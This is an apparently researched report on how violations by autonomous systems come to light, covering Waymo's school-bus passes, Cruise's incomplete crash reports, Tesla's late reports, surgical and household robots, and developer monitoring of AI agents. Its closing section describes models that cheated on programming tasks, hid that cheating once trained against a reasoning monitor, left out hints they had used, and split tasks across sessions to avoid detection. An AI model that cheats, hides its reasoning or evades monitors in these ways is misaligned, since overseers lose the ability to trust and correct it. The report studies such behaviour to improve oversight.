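Less severe crashes are more common, so they need fewer miles. Over its 271.3 million miles, Waymo reports these differences from human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

- 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58;
- 82% fewer crashes with any injury;
- 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle.

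An independent study also found that the cars crash less often, though it covers an earlier period. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That is 68% lower than the rate for human drivers, which was 4.06 according to Smart Cities Dive. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a rate 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to compare.

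Driverless cars injure fewer people partly because they often travel empty. Among the more severe crashes, Jang found that empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injured someone. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off airbags fell by a similar amount. This seems a good answer to the claim that empty cars explain most of the improvement, but exactly how much injuries fell remains uncertain.

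These comparisons are possible because Waymo publishes its mileage. US law doesn't require this, and most of its competitors don't do it. Without mileage, it's hard to tell whether a rise in incidents just reflects more driving. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared incident counts with 23.4 million autonomous miles in California. The count rose slightly over time and the rate per mile fell, though neither trend was statistically significant. The rate is rough because it divides incidents from several jurisdictions by miles driven only in California.

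Teoh and colleagues also had to read hundreds of crash reports by hand, with at least two of the three researchers agreeing on each one. They call this method unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS concludes that the current data collection system is not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

None of these figures includes violations that did not lead to a crash, so a company that finds nearly all of its severe crashes may still detect only a small share of its violations.

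### Why Britain has no numerical target

The Department for Transport left a numerical target out of its draft safety principles of June 2026 partly because British deployments are too small to test one. A rough calculation supports this. If a British pilot fleet drove 500,000 miles, and human drivers there had police-reported crashes at the American rate of 4.06 per million miles, a fleet as safe as those drivers would have about two crashes on average and a 13% chance of none. A record with no crashes would therefore not show that the fleet was safer than human drivers, let alone safer by a set percentage.

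The Department for Transport also has to decide what to compare the vehicles with, which more driving would not settle. Safety varies between types of road, so a company could meet a national target by choosing easy roads. Official statistics may not include every collision, and some police forces have had trouble collecting data, which makes local comparisons unreliable.

The refusal seems sensible for authorisation, when a vehicle has little or no record, but less convincing as a permanent policy. If a company drives tens of millions of miles a year in Britain, the government could test numerical claims about common crashes, though probably not about deaths.

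### Does a larger fleet make detection easier?

If the robotaxi company grows tenfold, to 50,000 school bus encounters a week, with the same violation rate, it will commit 50 violations a week, and a monitor that finds one in five will find ten of them. The company could recognise the pattern within days and test a fix in about two days instead of three weeks. A large fleet can therefore make up for a poor monitor if the company is looking for a pattern and the violation is fairly common.

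If the fleet were ten times as large, the same monitor would miss 40 violations a week instead of four, and any of them could involve a child crossing the road. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it would also raise 500 false alarms a week instead of 50. The company can estimate how often a common violation occurs by reviewing a random sample of the alerts, but it has to review every alert for a dangerous one.

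Very rare violations are even harder to find. If a violation happens once in 10 million encounters, the larger fleet would commit it about once every four years, and reviewers would see about 100,000 false alarms in that time. The company would need a much lower false alarm rate to make the search practical, and adding cars would not lower it.

A larger fleet also can't compensate for a monitor that always misses a particular kind of violation. If low sun hides the stop arm from both the driving software and the monitor, the detection rate for those encounters is zero, and 3/(nd) has no finite value for any n. With a larger fleet, a witness is more likely to see such a violation, but the company would then depend on the witness to report it.

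## How have violations by self-driving cars come to light?

The best-documented case of repeated violations by self-driving cars involves Waymo's cars and school buses. Most of what the public knows about it comes from outsiders' cameras. Waymo's own data is probably more complete, but the company has published little of it.

### The Atlanta video

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street while pupils were getting off. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out on the left. Its crossing arm, a bar that keeps children from walking too close to the front of the bus, was also out. According to NHTSA, the car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus near the pupils and drove off along its left side, past the stop arm.

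The Atlanta station WXIA-TV aired a video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. On October 17, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, citing media reports. Its opening summary listed only the Atlanta incident and no reports from Waymo, which didn't have to report violations that didn't involve a crash. NHTSA still thought it highly likely that there had been others, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

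According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, that the lights and stop sign were not visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children. This may explain why the car set off, but software that checked the whole recording afterwards could still have flagged the violation, because the car's cameras presumably recorded the stop arm as the car drove past it.

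Waymo told NHTSA in its recall report that "field monitoring" had found an event from the same day, September 22, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then went on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo later determined that this was the first known example of the defect. It may have been the Atlanta event, but Waymo named no city, and NHTSA said the Atlanta car stopped first.

Waymo also did not explain what field monitoring involved or how soon it found the event. The term could cover an automatic trigger, a routine review or an employee seeing the television report. So it is unclear whether Waymo or a bystander noticed it first.

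### What the school buses recorded in Austin

The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) had much better evidence than a single video. It had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* explains that the cameras automatically send footage of apparent violations to a contractor, BusPatrol.

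Austin's school district did not recognise the pattern until it heard what had happened in Atlanta and reviewed its own footage. Its assistant police chief said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that bus drivers had not reported any of the violations. By November 20 the district had counted 19 since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week, according to its letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

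Waymo's cars would have been easy to overlook because they accounted for less than 1% of illegal school bus passes in Austin. Drivers there illegally pass a little over 7,000 school buses a year, or about 195 a week, assuming a 36-week school year. Nobody has published how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered, so these figures do not show that Waymo's cars behaved better.

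Waymo also received evidence in the mail, because Austin sends a citation to the registered owner of the offending vehicle, which for these cars is Waymo, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Waymo told NHTSA about 12 citations related to the defect, all for events between September 25 and November 14. The district recorded 19 violations in Austin alone, so at least seven of them either did not lead to a citation or, in Waymo's view, had a different cause. A different cause is plausible for the earliest violations, because the district's recordings begin on August 19 and Waymo did not deploy the defective software widely until mid-September.

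In October Waymo's engineers identified the defect while analysing an increase in the rate at which its cars passed extended stop arms. Waymo was apparently already monitoring this kind of violation in some form, because otherwise it couldn't have seen the increase. But the recall report doesn't give the rates or the day in October when the analysis began, so the analysis might have started before NHTSA opened its inquiry, or because of it.

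In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated December 3, NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each car had met, how Waymo first learned of each incident, and how it monitored whether its cars obeyed the signals on buses. Waymo had until January 20, 2026 to reply. Its answers do not appear to be public, so an outsider can't tell how many of the 19 violations in Austin Waymo had found before the school district did.

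### A fix that arrived in stages

Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided on October 30 to release a software fix outside the normal schedule. The company installed it car by car between November 5 and November 17. On November 5 it also sent Austin ISD a letter that, according to the district, assured it that software updates were in place to resolve the issue. Five more violations followed, the last on November 14.

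The district complained that the updates were "not working as intended nor as quickly as required". The five violations are good evidence that the fix was slow, but weak evidence that it did not work, because all of them happened before the last cars received it. Waymo could have looked up which software each offending car was running, but the district had no way to check and had reason to believe that the problem was over.

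The district therefore asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined. On November 24, NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped operating at those times, whether it had a suitable fix, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

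On December 1, two weeks after every affected car had received the fix, a Waymo car passed another Austin bus that was loading students. A district official told Fox Business that the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*).

Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall the next day, and the company filed it on December 10 as recall 25E084. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles but brought no new software, because Waymo had finished installing the corrective update in November. When Waymo announced the recall, it said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The chronology in the recall report omits the December 1 event. A different cause would explain the omission, but it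 would also mean that the recall had not dealt with the event.

In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there in a four-hour session. The district recorded two or three more violations afterwards. A session like this can show whether the software recognises each type of bus, but not much about a failure that might happen once in thousands of encounters, or one that depends on traffic, an awkward junction or a mistake by remote staff.

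### The wrong answer on January 12

Remote staff made such a mistake on January 12, 2026, in the event described at the start of the first section. According to the NTSB, the empty Waymo car was travelling towards the bus and was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three human drivers then passed the bus on the other side of the road. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth driver went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed.

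The November fix was supposed to stop the software from prioritizing other vehicles' progress over waiting for the bus. Even if it worked perfectly, it might not have prevented this violation, because the car did wait, then asked a person and received a wrong answer. But the design also contributed, because Waymo chose to let one answer from a remote employee release a car that had already stopped correctly. Waymo could have required a second opinion or told the car to wait whenever its own cameras detected a stop arm.

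This violation should also have been among the easier ones for Waymo to detect. The company presumably had the question, the answer, the time of each and the car's video. Software could have found every case in which an agent answered "No" to this question, and a second person could have checked the images. It is not publicly known whether Waymo did anything like this or learned of the event from the district. Five weeks earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo about the role of remote assistance around school buses.

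The NTSB opened an investigation in January, and School Bus Fleet reported at the time that the agency's detailed report would take one to two years. The agency later added a March 25 event, in which a Waymo car passed an Austin bus as children were boarding, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026).

### Did the fix fail?

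Public records allow a rough sorting of the incidents around the date on which Waymo says it completed the fix.

| Date | Incident | Before or after November 17, 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| August 19 to November 14, 2025 | 19 violations in Austin, five of them after Waymo's letter | Before |
| September 22, 2025 | The Atlanta event | Before |
| December 1, 2025 | A car passes a bus that has had its lights on for nearly a minute | After |
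| By mid-January 2026 | Two or three others, which bring Austin's total to 24 | Almost certainly after |
| January 12, 2026 | A car passes a bus after remote assistance answers wrongly | After |
| January 14, 2026 | A car passes a bus on a special-needs route | After |
| March 25, 2026 | A car passes a bus that is loading children | After |
| Various | Other violations in Atlanta | Unclear |

Public schools in Atlanta recorded six violations by Waymo's cars, according to The Straits Times, which does not give their dates. The Los Angeles school district had no documented incidents, according to Education Week (2026). Waymo's cars may have committed fewer violations in Los Angeles, or nobody may have been recording violations there.

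On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its evaluation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. In a recall query, NHTSA investigates whether a recall solved the problem. NHTSA wrote that "a majority of incidents" came after the date of the remedy, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. By mid-November, NHTSA had announced no finding on whether the fix had failed. It still had to assess the remedy and identify what caused the later incidents, and it could then press Waymo for a new or wider recall.

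The public list does not match NHTSA's description. It contains about 20 incidents from before the fix and only six or seven from after it, so NHTSA must either know of later incidents that are not public or have left out many of the earlier ones. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, notes that NHTSA listed eight citations from Austin but kept the total and the number of reports from the manufacturer confidential. This suggests, but does not prove, that Waymo's own records contain violations that no outsider has reported.

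Even if most violations came after the fix, they didn't necessarily become more frequent. Waymo had the defective software in wide use for about two months before it completed the fix, but almost a year has passed since then, and its weekly mileage roughly doubled in that time. In Austin, the district recorded about five violations in the five or six school weeks between the full fix and mid-January, compared with about eight expected at the earlier rate. The rate may therefore have fallen, but a drop of this size would happen by chance about one time in six if the underlying rate hadn't changed.

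Waymo says in its defence that none of these incidents led to a collision, that its cars encounter thousands of school buses a week, and that they have received no citations since March 2026. A few violations among thousands of encounters is a low rate, but without a precise number of encounters, nobody can compare it with the rate for human drivers, who were also breaking the law in some of the videos.

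The lack of citations since March is better evidence of improvement, at least in Austin, where the buses have cameras. That period includes the start of a new school year as well as the summer holidays. But Waymo is the only source for this claim, and a car can pass a bus illegally without receiving a citation, as happened on September 22, according to Waymo's recall report.

Waymo claimed a "material improvement" earlier in the year. Koopman, a safety researcher, objected in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* (2026) that this is easier to achieve when the starting point is ten times worse than it should be. Koopman was right that a lower rate may still be too high, but that doesn't establish what rate would be acceptable. The answer depends on whether the cars are compared with typical drivers, who often pass school buses, or with careful drivers, who don't.

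### Cruise had the video

The main uncertainty in the school bus case is how much Waymo noticed. Cruise, by contrast, clearly knew in October 2023 that its car had dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The car stopped after hitting her, then dragged her while pulling over because its software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, after which pulling over would have been reasonable.

Discovering the Cruise crash did not require a sophisticated monitor, because emergency services arrived within minutes. The dragging was less obvious to officials, but Cruise had it on video. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate its response, found that staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, before they met regulators. In those meetings, staff played the video but generally did not mention the dragging, because they expected officials to see it in the video. Connection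 problems may have kept some officials from seeing the whole video.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that the cars would stay still after such a crash.

Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging, although the company already knew about it. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA for the incomplete reports. In a separate agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted submitting a false report and accepted a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

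Quinn Emanuel mostly blamed poor leadership, poor coordination and a hostile attitude to regulators. Carelessness rather than deception could explain what happened in the meetings, since Cruise did try to show officials the full recording but had trouble with its internet connection. It does not explain the written report, because Cruise knew its car had dragged someone and had no good reason to leave that out.

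### Tesla's traffic violations and late reports

NHTSA has two inquiries into Tesla that concern how events come to light. One of them, opened in August 2025, examines why Tesla reported many crashes several months or more after they happened. The federal crash-reporting order at the time generally required companies to report a crash within one or five days of receiving notice of it. Tesla attributed the delays to a data-collection problem, which it told NHTSA it had fixed.

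Whether Tesla broke that rule depends on what caused the delays. If the cars' data reached Tesla on time but sat unread or in the wrong queue, Tesla knew or could have known of the crashes and reported them late. If the data never arrived, Tesla may have met the deadline despite failing to detect crashes for months. NHTSA said it would look into the cause of the delays and whether the reports were complete.

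The other inquiry, from October 2025, covers about 2.9 million cars with Full Self-Driving (FSD). NHTSA was concerned about cars that drove through red lights or into opposing lanes. Unlike Waymo's empty cars, these had drivers who could report violations, and their complaints became the largest source of known violations. Drivers are unlikely to report everything, because they may not notice a red light if they aren't watching the road, or may brake and then forget about it.

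NHTSA also learned from the authorities in Maryland that several Teslas had made the same mistake at one intersection in Joppa, which Tesla then addressed. A company with data from millions of cars should be able to find places where many of them repeat an error just by mapping where drivers intervene. It is not publicly known whether Tesla had already found the problem in Joppa before the authorities raised it.

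Tesla can retrieve data quickly in some cases. In June 2026 one of its cars crashed into a house in Texas and killed a woman, and local authorities first reported that the driver-assistance system had been engaged. That month Tesla's head of AI announced that the driver had overridden Full Self-Driving by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The NTSB's preliminary findings support this account, according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026). Tesla may not be able to process every crash as fast, since a fatal crash in the news gets far more attention than a routine one. The case also shows why outsiders need access to the same data, because a company has an obvious reason to publish quickly when the data favours it.

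Neither inquiry into Tesla appears to have published findings yet, and the late reports alone do not prove that Tesla meant to hide anything.

### Four different failures

A manufacturer can fail to notice a violation, misjudge it, fail to fix its cause, or fail to tell the people who need to know. Distinguishing these failures makes the cases easier to understand, because a remedy for one may not fix the others.

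A company fails to notice a violation when it never reaches anyone there who could recognise it. Tesla's missing crash data and some of the violations in Austin may be examples. Better triggers, random audits and outside reports would help.

A company may misjudge the evidence it has. Staff may dismiss an event as harmless, miss its connection to other events, or accept a risk that they should not. Waymo may have lost time this way if it saw the September 22 event promptly but did not recognise a defect until weeks later. It also made a judgement about risk when it refused to suspend service during school bus hours, which Austin ISD thought was wrong. More data might not have changed that decision, so the remedy is more likely to be a clear rule for when to restrict operations, or a reviewer who does not answer to the people running the service.

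A company fails to fix a problem if its remedy doesn't work, arrives too slowly, or removes only one of several causes. Waymo's violations after November 17 could mean either that its remedy didn't work or that it removed only one cause. The January 12 incident clearly involved a cause other than the one in the recall report, and NHTSA's query should help establish whether the rest did too.

Cruise detected that its car had dragged a pedestrian and understood that this was serious, but left the dragging out of its reports to regulators. Better monitoring would have made no difference. Penalties for incomplete reports address such omissions directly.

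To tell these failures apart, an investigator needs to know when the violation happened, when the company first flagged it, when it recognised the cause, when the fix reached each car and when the company informed the authorities. Waymo's first known violation happened on September 22. The company recognised the cause some time in October, deployed the fix between November 5 and 17 and filed the recall report on December 10. The date on which its monitoring flagged the event is not public, so one cannot tell whether Waymo was slow to notice the violation or to recognise its cause.

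Publicised cases also exaggerate how often outsiders find violations first, because a company that corrects a minor fault in a routine update usually has no reason to announce it. Zoox's lane crossings became public only because the company decided that they amounted to a defect. Suppose a company finds 90 of its fleet's 100 violations and outsiders find the other ten. If journalists report all ten, but only five of the company's 90 appear in recall reports, outsiders will seem to have found two-thirds of the violations when they found only a tenth. Violations that nobody noticed would not appear in either count.

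## How are surgical robots, household robots and AI agents monitored?

Waymo and Zoox run their own cars, so they can read whatever the cars save. Surgical robots usually belong to hospitals and household robots to families, and AI agents often work inside a customer's software. Their manufacturers therefore depend partly on other people to find out what the machines did.

| | Surgical robots | Household robots | AI agents |
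|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data? | The hospital, and the manufacturer if the robot is connected | The owner, and the manufacturer if the robot uploads | The developer, the customer or both |
| Which violations are easiest to see? | Malfunctions that interrupt an operation | Injuries and damage that the household notices | Forbidden actions in a recorded session |
| Who must report? | Manufacturers and, for deaths and serious injuries, hospitals | Manufacturers, under general product law | Developers of the most powerful models, for very serious incidents |
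| What public evidence exists? | A large database with many gaps | Scattered complaints and news reports | Laboratory tests of monitors, and a few disclosed incidents |

### Who reports a surgical robot's mistakes?

Most surgical robots have little autonomy. The best-known one, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, translates a surgeon's hand movements into smaller movements of instruments inside the patient. A wrong cut may therefore be due to the surgeon, the robot or both.

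The robot also has on-board monitors. If they detect a problem that the robot can't recover from by itself, the robot displays an error, and the staff must restart it or finish the operation another way. The staff will notice such an error, but they may not notice an instrument that moves a few millimetres without a command and touches nothing.

In the United States, medical device manufacturers report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, a manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again, even if it harmed no one. The deadline falls to five working days if the company must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if the FDA has asked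 for faster reports of that kind of event.

Under the underlying regulation, *21 CFR Part 803* (2024), the period starts when any of the manufacturer's employees becomes aware of the event, so a company can't delay the deadline by leaving a report with a junior technician. But this reporting duty doesn't require anyone to search the robots' logs for malfunctions that nobody has mentioned.

Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. They do not have to report malfunctions. If an instrument moves by itself and the surgeon stops it in time, the manufacturer may learn of it only if someone at the hospital complains, asks for a repair or sends the logs.

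The EU's Medical Device Regulation also requires manufacturers to actively and systematically gather data on a device's safety and performance throughout its lifetime, in much the same terms as Article 72 of the AI Act. They must report serious incidents, including those that might have led to death or a serious deterioration in someone's health, within 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on severity. They must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of a device's benefits and risks.

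### What 14 years of American reports contain

The EU has long lacked a public collection of reports comparable to the FDA's MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. For *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues wrote software to search more than 2.9 million MAUDE records from 2000 to 2013 and extract details from the written descriptions. They found 10,624 events involving surgical robots, during a period when American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations.

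| Type of event | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 144 | 1.4% |
| Injury | 1,391 | 13.1% |
| Malfunction | 8,061 | 75.9% |
| Other or unspecified | 1,028 | 9.7% |

These figures are old, and the 144 deaths were not necessarily caused by the robots. Of 86 deaths reported up to 2012, the reports attributed 43 to the inherent risks of surgery, ten to the patient's medical history and six to staff mistakes. Reports on the other 27 gave no usable cause. Device malfunctions were more prominent among injuries, with involvement in 254 of 410 cases.

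The category most relevant to safety principles is unintended operation, with 1,078 reports, including 52 injuries and two deaths. In some of these reports, instruments moved without a command from the surgeon. The category also includes instruments that didn't work, so the total is higher than the number of robots that acted on their own.

About 98% of the reports came from manufacturers and distributors, and 2% were voluntary. The database therefore mainly shows what companies learned about and decided to report. It recorded malfunctions in 0.46% of operations, whereas studies by individual hospitals found them in 3% on average. The ratio of these rates, about 15%, is a poor estimate of the share of malfunctions the database captured, because the hospital studies' rates ranged from 0.4% to 8% and hospitals may count minor faults that no one had to report. Alemzadeh and colleagues treat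 their counts as lower bounds.

Trends in the reports are also hard to interpret. The annual number of reports rose about 32-fold between 2006 and 2013, while the number of operations rose tenfold. The robots might have become less reliable, but people might also have reported problems more often. In 2012 the manufacturer changed how it reported broken instruments, and in early 2013 the FDA and the press raised concerns about robotic surgery. Changes in reporting are the likelier explanation for much of the increase, because the rate of reported injuries and deaths stayed roughly constant from 2007, at about 83 per 100,000 operations.

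Even a complete report may not settle who was responsible. In one case, an electronic component failed and the robot stopped with an error it could not recover from. The surgeon apparently chose to operate the camera by hand instead of switching to another surgical method, and the operation became very long and injured the patient. Poor training and troubleshooting procedures may also have contributed. A manufacturer that classed this as a component failure would fix only part of the problem.

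Later studies have used the same database for newer machines. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found 521 reports on hip-replacement robots from 2017 to 2021. The reports covered 546 events, of which 304 were hardware failures during surgery. But *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a later review, still describes the 2016 study as the source of the most comprehensive data on adverse events.

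### AI in medical devices

Reports like these depend on somebody noticing a problem. For example, an AI system that highlights blood vessels on the surgeon's screen might become slightly less accurate when the hospital buys a new camera. Nothing has broken, and surgeons may work around the errors without complaining, so there might never be a report.

When the FDA invited outside views in *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), it noted that changes in patients, clinical practice or input data can degrade an AI system's performance. It also said that companies mostly evaluate AI-enabled medical devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions.

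The FDA's main proposal on monitoring is a draft guidance from January 2025. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes it as advising that manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after sale. The guidance is still a draft, but the FDA has made finishing it a priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The FDA also wants to finish a separate draft guidance on surgical robots, published in September, but that draft covers what companies submit before they sell a robot.

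Industry groups and the endoscope maker Olympus want the FDA to rely on existing quality-management systems rather than new monitoring rules, according to *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. These systems already require companies to handle complaints, monitor feedback and correct faulty products. This is reasonable for faults that users can see, but complaint handling won't reveal a gradual loss of accuracy unless the company also compares the AI's output with the right answers.

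The FDA went further in an August 2026 discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a law-firm commentary, the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. A manufacturer might repeat standard tests at intervals, have clinicians review a sample of the AI's outputs, and watch for declining performance. The clinicians' review would be a version of the random audit described earlier, and could find errors that nobody had complained about.

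The paper also suggests judging risk by rating how independently the AI acts and how bad the consequences of a mistake could be. A robot that stitched tissue without supervision would presumably rate high on both. Lenz doubts that the FDA will readily accept less certainty in exchange for more monitoring, because it has been reluctant to do so in the past.

None of this is required yet. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA's page on the paper, states that the paper proposes no policy change and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. The paper received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

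### Robots in the home

Household robots have no common incident register. In the United States, a manufacturer must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its product has a dangerous defect or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury. Consumers can report incidents to the Commission's public database, and the Commission also collects injury data from a sample of hospital emergency departments. These systems cover every kind of consumer product, so an injury from a robot vacuum cleaner may be grouped with injuries from ordinary ones. No one publishes how many hours household robots spend near people, so the exposure is unknown.

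These systems are most likely to record injuries and serious damage. The South Korean vacuum cleaner that caught a woman's hair became known because paramedics had to free her. If a humanoid robot leaves a hot pan where a toddler could reach it, and a parent moves the pan, probably no one outside the house will have a record of it.

The same event may not show up in the robot's performance figures. A manufacturer could easily count how often its robots complete their chores, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on AI-controlled robots, points out that the completion rate does not distinguish success achieved safely from success achieved through unsafe behaviour. For example, a robot that cooks dinner but leaves the pan within reach would still count as having completed its task.

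On-board monitors are also harder to design for these robots than for cars. A car can usually reduce the danger by braking, but a humanoid that stops while balancing or carrying something heavy may fall or drop its load. In a long task, an early mistake may become apparent only when the robot touches something. According to the survey, monitoring gives limited protection if it detects a problem too late or the people supervising the robot lack the information, time or authority to step in.

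Fleet monitoring misses some violations at each step, and household robots add another step because owners can refuse to share data or keep the robot offline. Suppose 60% of owners allow uploads, their robots save recordings of half their violations, and the manufacturer's software flags 80% of those. The manufacturer then finds 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 24% of violations. Better software for reviewing the recordings could raise this to 30% at most.

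Owners have good reasons to refuse monitoring. In 2022 *MIT Technology Review* reported that images taken by test versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner, including one of a woman on a toilet, had appeared in private social media groups. Contract workers had received the images to label the objects in them. The manufacturer, iRobot, said that the images came from development robots never sold to the public and that the testers had agreed to share data. But agreeing to share data to train a robot doesn't mean that someone expects strangers to circulate pictures of their bathroom.

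A robot could instead analyse the video on board and upload only a summary, for instance that its gripper exceeded a force limit while a person was within 30 cm. The manufacturer could then count such events across the fleet and compare software versions, but without the video an analyst could not check whether a person was really there or find events in which the robot failed to detect one.

Manufacturers publish some information about who can look through their robots' cameras. The Norwegian-American company 1X, which began taking orders for its NEO humanoid in October 2025, has explained that a remote worker can guide the robot through chores it hasn't learned. Owners have to approve these sessions, and can mark areas as off limits and have people blurred in the video. These privacy controls are useful, but they aren't evidence of how often the robot behaves dangerously or how much of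 this 1X detects. A remote worker might notice dangerous behaviour during a session, but not when the robot is working alone.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

A lawsuit provides a rare, disputed account of safety work inside a humanoid robot company. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, sued the company in California, alleging that it had dismissed him for raising safety concerns. He alleged that he had warned executives that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also claimed that the company had weakened a safety plan after showing it to investors.

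Figure replied that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would show in court that his allegations were false. His claims should therefore not count as evidence that Figure's robots are dangerous or that the company ignored warnings.

The case shows how little outsiders can check. If a robot damages a refrigerator on its manufacturer's premises and nobody is hurt, the event generally wouldn't appear in any public register. The public may hear of it only from an employee, who may be well informed but is also in a dispute with the company.

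### What can a developer read?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by using other software. The model's developer corresponds to the manufacturer of a robot. The operator is often a business that builds the model into its own product.

A typical AI agent works in a cycle. The operator's software sends the model a task, and the model may write out its reasoning before it produces a tool call, which is a structured request such as "open this file". The software carries out the request and sends back the result, which the model uses to generate its next response. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can record every message in this exchange.

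The developer's record is in some ways more complete than a car's. It contains the exact instructions and requested actions, and it does not depend on cameras, which glare can impair. But the developer sees the outside world only through the results that the tools return. If an agent deletes a file, the developer can read the request and the confirmation, but may be unable to tell that the file was the customer's only copy.

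A monitor has to compare each of an agent's actions with its task and permissions. Opening a payroll file, for example, is routine if the agent prepares salaries but a violation if it was asked to fix the office calendar. The developer may not know what the agent was allowed to do, because the operator may have set the task and permissions somewhere the developer can't see.

A model's written reasoning can help with monitoring because it sometimes shows what the model is trying to do. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested monitors on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks in two ways. A monitor that could read the model's reasoning detected 95% of the cheating, while one that saw only its actions detected 60%. When the researchers trained the model to avoid reasoning that the monitor would flag, it sometimes continued to cheat without mentioning it. A developer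 that wants to keep this evidence should avoid penalising the model for what it writes in its reasoning.

The reasoning can be incomplete even without such training. In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet questions with hints about the answer, and the model mentioned the hint in only about 25% of the cases where it had used it. Both experiments used older models, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. Still, a monitor should not treat harmless-looking reasoning as proof that the action was harmless.

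Software reviews the sessions first, often using model judges like those discussed earlier. Fast checks can block an action before it happens, while slower ones can analyze the whole session afterwards or compare several sessions. Comparing sessions is necessary when agents divide a task so that no single step looks suspicious. People then read a small share of what the software flags.

### Sessions that the developer can't read

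Businesses often don't want an AI agent's developer to keep their legal documents or source code. Some have agreements under which the developer stores no record of their sessions. The developer might still run an automatic check during a session, but it can't go back and search those sessions for a kind of violation it discovers later.

In 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system that uses a model to summarise conversations, remove private details and group similar ones. Analysts see the groups rather than the individual conversations, so they can find common patterns without exposing each customer. Clio is less suited to rare violations, because a single dangerous session may not form a group.

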